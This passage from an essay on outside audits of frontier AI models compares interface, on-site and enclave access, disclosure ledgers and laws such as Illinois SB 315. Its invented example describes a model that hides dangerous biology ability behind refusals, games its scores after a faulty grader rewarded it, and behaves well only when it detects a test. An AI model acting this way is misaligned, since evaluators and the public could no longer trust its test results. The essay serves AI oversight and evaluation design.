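**An independent arbiter** could decide whether a developer's reason for delay is good enough. This would help most with flaws that nobody can repair, such as a jailbreak for weights that people have already downloaded. Anthropic already aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days. The arbiter would need to see the evidence, so it could leak from one more place. The number of cases is also a problem in software security. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich says case-by-case negotiation is becoming unmanageable. Safety audits produce far fewer disputes, so an arbiter is more practical for them.

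**A right to say that something is missing** reveals the least and is the easiest to grant. METR used such a right when it listed what Anthropic had redacted from its assessment. Anthropic does something similar for software flaws with a public ledger. The ledger holds 7,349 hashes, each computed from the details of one finding. Each entry at first shows only its hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check that the published details match the original hash, and withdrawn entries stay visible.

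An evaluator could publish a ledger like this at the end of an audit. The developer could still delay the details, but it could no longer hide that a finding existed or quietly weaken it. A ledger can't reveal a finding that nobody entered. The dates in Anthropic's ledger also come from its own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. An evaluator can avoid this dating problem by giving a copy of its ledger to an outside body on the day the audit ends.

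Anthropic withholds this right in its bounty terms by asking testers not to mention that a flaw exists. Evaluators should secure it before the audit begins, along with a default publication date that only an arbiter can extend. That date should apply to the conclusion and its severity. A working jailbreak or a transcript about a pathogen can stay restricted while it is dangerous, provided the public knows it exists and someone independent of the developer has read it.

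## The arrangements compared on one audit

A developer can combine staged disclosure with interfaces, on-site work or enclaves, because those three control what evaluators can find, while staged disclosure controls who hears about the findings. The trade-offs are easiest to compare on a single audit. The example below is invented, including its staffing figures.

### The model and the team

A developer plans to release a model in ten weeks. Before then, an outside team must find out whether the model gives dangerous help in biology and whether it has a hidden objective. The team has written 300 unpublished laboratory questions and a marking guide. It also plans to give the model software tools in a simulated workplace and watch for cheating.

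Suppose the model has both problems. It can work out why a dangerous procedure failed as well as an expert could, but its refusals hide this ability. It also pursues high scores instead of good work, because a faulty grader in one stage of training rewarded code that only appeared to run. The model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The clearest evidence is in the records of that training stage, and one engineer remembers that the scores looked too good.

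### Through an interface

Four people work remotely for five weeks, or 20 person-weeks. They can query the normal model and a helpful-only version, fine-tune a copy, and train probes on the developer's machines.

The biology question is the easier one. The normal model refuses most of the 300 questions, while the helpful-only version answers them as well as an expert. The team soon knows what the safeguards block, so it spends most of its remaining time trying to get past them.

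A probe distinguishes tests from real use, so the model's good behaviour in the simulated workplace may not carry over to real use. But the team, which lacks the training data, can't tell what the hidden objective is. Anthropic's AI auditor, which also lacked the training data, found a similar objective in no more than about 15% of its attempts.

The team sees dangerous answers but learns little about how the developer built the model. The developer can read all 300 questions and could train its next model on them. The main remaining hazard is a breach of the team's security. A thief with one of the team's logins could use the helpful-only model, and the team's stored transcripts include the most dangerous answers. The public gets the scores and a description of the method but can't check which model produced the scores.

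### On site

Six people now spend eight weeks in the developer's offices, for a total of 48 person-weeks. Real visits vary widely. According to METR (2026), one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of AI agents. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks.

The biology result is the same, but the transcripts never leave the developer's machines. The team discovers the hidden objective by hearing about the odd scores from the engineer and finding the faulty grader in the training records. If the developer allowed only pre-approved conversations, as OpenAI does with Apollo, the team might never hear about the scores and would have to find the fault on its own.

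The team leaves knowing how the company trains its models and where its monitoring is weak, but may not be free to discuss this even with colleagues. The three-week visit produced a 26-page report for Anthropic. Only some of METR's staff received a redacted version, though METR published more detailed findings in May. Outsiders get a better-informed verdict than they would from an audit done through an interface, but they can check less of the evidence.

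### In an enclave

The work takes five people six weeks, or 30 person-weeks. They spend much of that time agreeing on a program with the developer's engineers and trying it on a public model.

This arrangement suits the biology test best because the questions and the weights both stay secret and the program deletes the dangerous answers. If both sides publish the program and the attestation, outsiders who trust the hardware can check that this code produced the score, but they can't tell whether the questions were good.

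The search for a hidden objective goes less well. The agreed program includes the probe, so the team again learns that the model distinguishes tests from real use. To follow up, the team needs either operations that the developer approved in advance or another round of review, and it can't use the enclave to learn what the engineer remembers.

### With staged publication added

Staged publication would add perhaps three person-weeks to the audit, spread over several months. The developer and government testers would get the working jailbreaks immediately, and an independent reader would see the evidence withheld from the public.

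Because the model is unreleased, ordinary attackers can't find the flaws themselves, and the launch is a natural deadline. By then the team publishes its conclusions, how severe the flaws are, and whether the repairs worked. If the developer postpones the launch to make repairs, publication can wait too, unless the company is already using the model internally in a way that puts others at risk.

Afterwards, the biology transcripts stay restricted. The finding that a faulty grader taught the model to cheat is of little use to criminals and could help other developers avoid the same mistake, so the team can publish it in full once it has removed any real trade secrets. The public can then check whether the developer met the deadline, but must still rely on the independent reader for the biology.

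### Which hazards remain

| Route to harm | Interface | On site | Enclave | Staged publication added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Weights stay with the developer, but a stolen login opens an unfiltered model | No outside logins, but more people near the weights | Low if the developer hosts the machine, higher if the team does | No change |
| Dangerous test materials | Both sides may hold questions and transcripts | The developer holds nearly everything | The team keeps its questions, and the program deletes the answers | Fewer people receive the transcripts |
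| The model acts on outsiders | Depends on the team's network limits and monitoring | The developer's monitors can watch, but its own systems are within reach | The program needs its own monitor | No change during the test, but faster warnings afterwards |
| Inside knowledge of the model | Limited to what the interface returns | Greatest, because people remember | Limited to the agreed results | Evaluators know as much, but publish less of it |
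| Attackers learn from the report | Working jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and gaps in the company's monitoring | Little beyond the scores | Working details go only to those who need them |

### What each arrangement changes in the inequality

Deeper access is worthwhile when p × Δs × L > Δh × H. None of the arrangements changes p, the chance that the model has a serious flaw. An interface keeps Δh, the added chance of a leak, low, but it also limits Δs, the added chance of finding the flaw. Working on site raises both. It may also lower H, the loss from a leak, because evaluators are more likely to reveal a training method by accident than to lose the weights. An enclave lowers Δh the most but barely raises Δs when nobody knows what to look for.

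With p = 0.05 and L = H = 100, as before, invented values for the other two terms give:

| Arrangement | Δs | Expected benefit | Δh | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| On site | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Enclave | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The ranking is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If working on site raised the chance of finding the flaw by 0.15 instead of 0.20, the on-site audit's net benefit would fall to 0.15 and it would rank last. The inequality also leaves out the cost of staff, which would count against the on-site audit.

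Staged publication mainly affects L, the loss averted by finding the flaw. The table assumes that the developer repairs every flaw the team finds. If the developer left 40% of them unrepaired, L would fall to 60 and the on-site audit's benefit would fall to 0.60, which equals its expected loss. If a publication date raised the share of repairs to 90%, the benefit would rise to 0.90. Publishing adds some risk, which the team keeps small by withholding the working prompts.

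Δs also differs between the two questions. Being on site adds almost nothing to the biology test, but it was decisive in finding the hidden objective. The developer could therefore run the biology questions in an enclave and invite two or three people in to study the training records. Fewer outsiders would then learn the company's secrets, and those who did would never see the dangerous answers. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries already divide audits between teams in this way.

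### Two frameworks for choosing access

Hurel and colleagues' framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), which draws on discussions with 39 experts, lists seven kinds of access and rates how much each contributes to harms such as model theft. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps considerably, and "low" that it helps only indirectly.

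For the invented audit, fine-tuning gets a high risk rating for jailbreaks and for tampering with the model. The training records get a high rating for helping someone build a similar model. Test results get some of the lowest ratings overall, but a high rating for accidental exposure, which fits METR's trouble with its database.

Hurel and colleagues then match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. They make the developer responsible for the technical controls and have both sides share responsibility for nearly all the rest. The team in the example would have to pass a security assessment before getting access, follow rules for storing transcripts, and report any dangerous ability to the developer within an agreed number of hours.

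The framework mainly addresses harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, so it offers little help with a model that attacks outsiders during a test. It also doesn't specify how much access is enough.

Brundage and colleagues start from how confident people need to be in the result. They define four AI Assurance Levels, each of which demands more access than the one below:

| Level | Time | What auditors need | What they can catch |
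|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with written reasoning, token scores and the option to turn filters off, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, detailed safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results |
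| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major training runs that the company hasn't disclosed |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Active attempts to deceive the auditors |

These levels are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe access alone. The two scales don't match exactly. For example, AAL-1 includes token scores, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2.

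The interface audit in the example would reach about AAL-1, because the team relies on the developer's word for most of what it can't test. The on-site audit could reach AAL-2. The enclave fits the scale badly. It provides strong evidence for one score through attestation, which belongs with the hardware checks of AAL-4, but very little evidence about the company, because it leaves the company's records and staff unexamined.

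Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

Hurel and colleagues worry mainly about someone exploiting the evaluator's access, while the upper assurance levels are meant to catch a developer that lies. AAL-3 requires access to training data and model internals, where Hurel and colleagues see some of the greatest risks. The frameworks work best in sequence, with the assurance level setting how much the audit must establish and RUSI's controls protecting the access this requires. If the team in the example had chosen its access only for its low risk, it would have missed the hidden objective.

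### Who decides

For now, the developer usually decides how much access evaluators get, through its contracts with them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes standards for access as fragmented, with companies setting different terms for each group. Those terms can be generous. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had involved. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, which would give companies a stronger reason to grant it.

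The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and can evaluate their models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government preview of some new models before release. The threshold for which models it covers is classified.

The US government can also cut off access. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending every customer, RUSI reports. The order could have abruptly stopped an audit by a foreign team. Britain's AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so the order did not shut foreign testers out for long.

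Illinois will take part of the decision away from developers. California and New York already impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois is the first state to add a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits from 1 January 2028 for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that reaches the same ability with fewer calculations than that is exempt.

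The auditor must get all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of the documents that the Act makes developers publish. In return, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing anything, and impose confidentiality. These terms are close to the on-site arrangement and reduce the chance of a leak in much the same way. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to defend a critical report months later.

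The Act also includes a simple form of staged disclosure. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy, so nobody independent of both the developer and its auditor is guaranteed to see the full evidence.

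SB 315 would not have required the invented audit. Its auditors check whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework and the Act's other rules on safety planning and reporting. They could confirm that the company had carried out the biology assessment it promised, but they wouldn't have to repeat the assessment or look for a hidden objective. A yearly audit might also come after the launch.

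The duty to report critical safety incidents also has gaps. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, so the team's discovery in the simulated workplace would probably not qualify.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and Brundage and colleagues say this arrangement has caused recurring problems in other industries. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company just large enough to fall under the Act, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.
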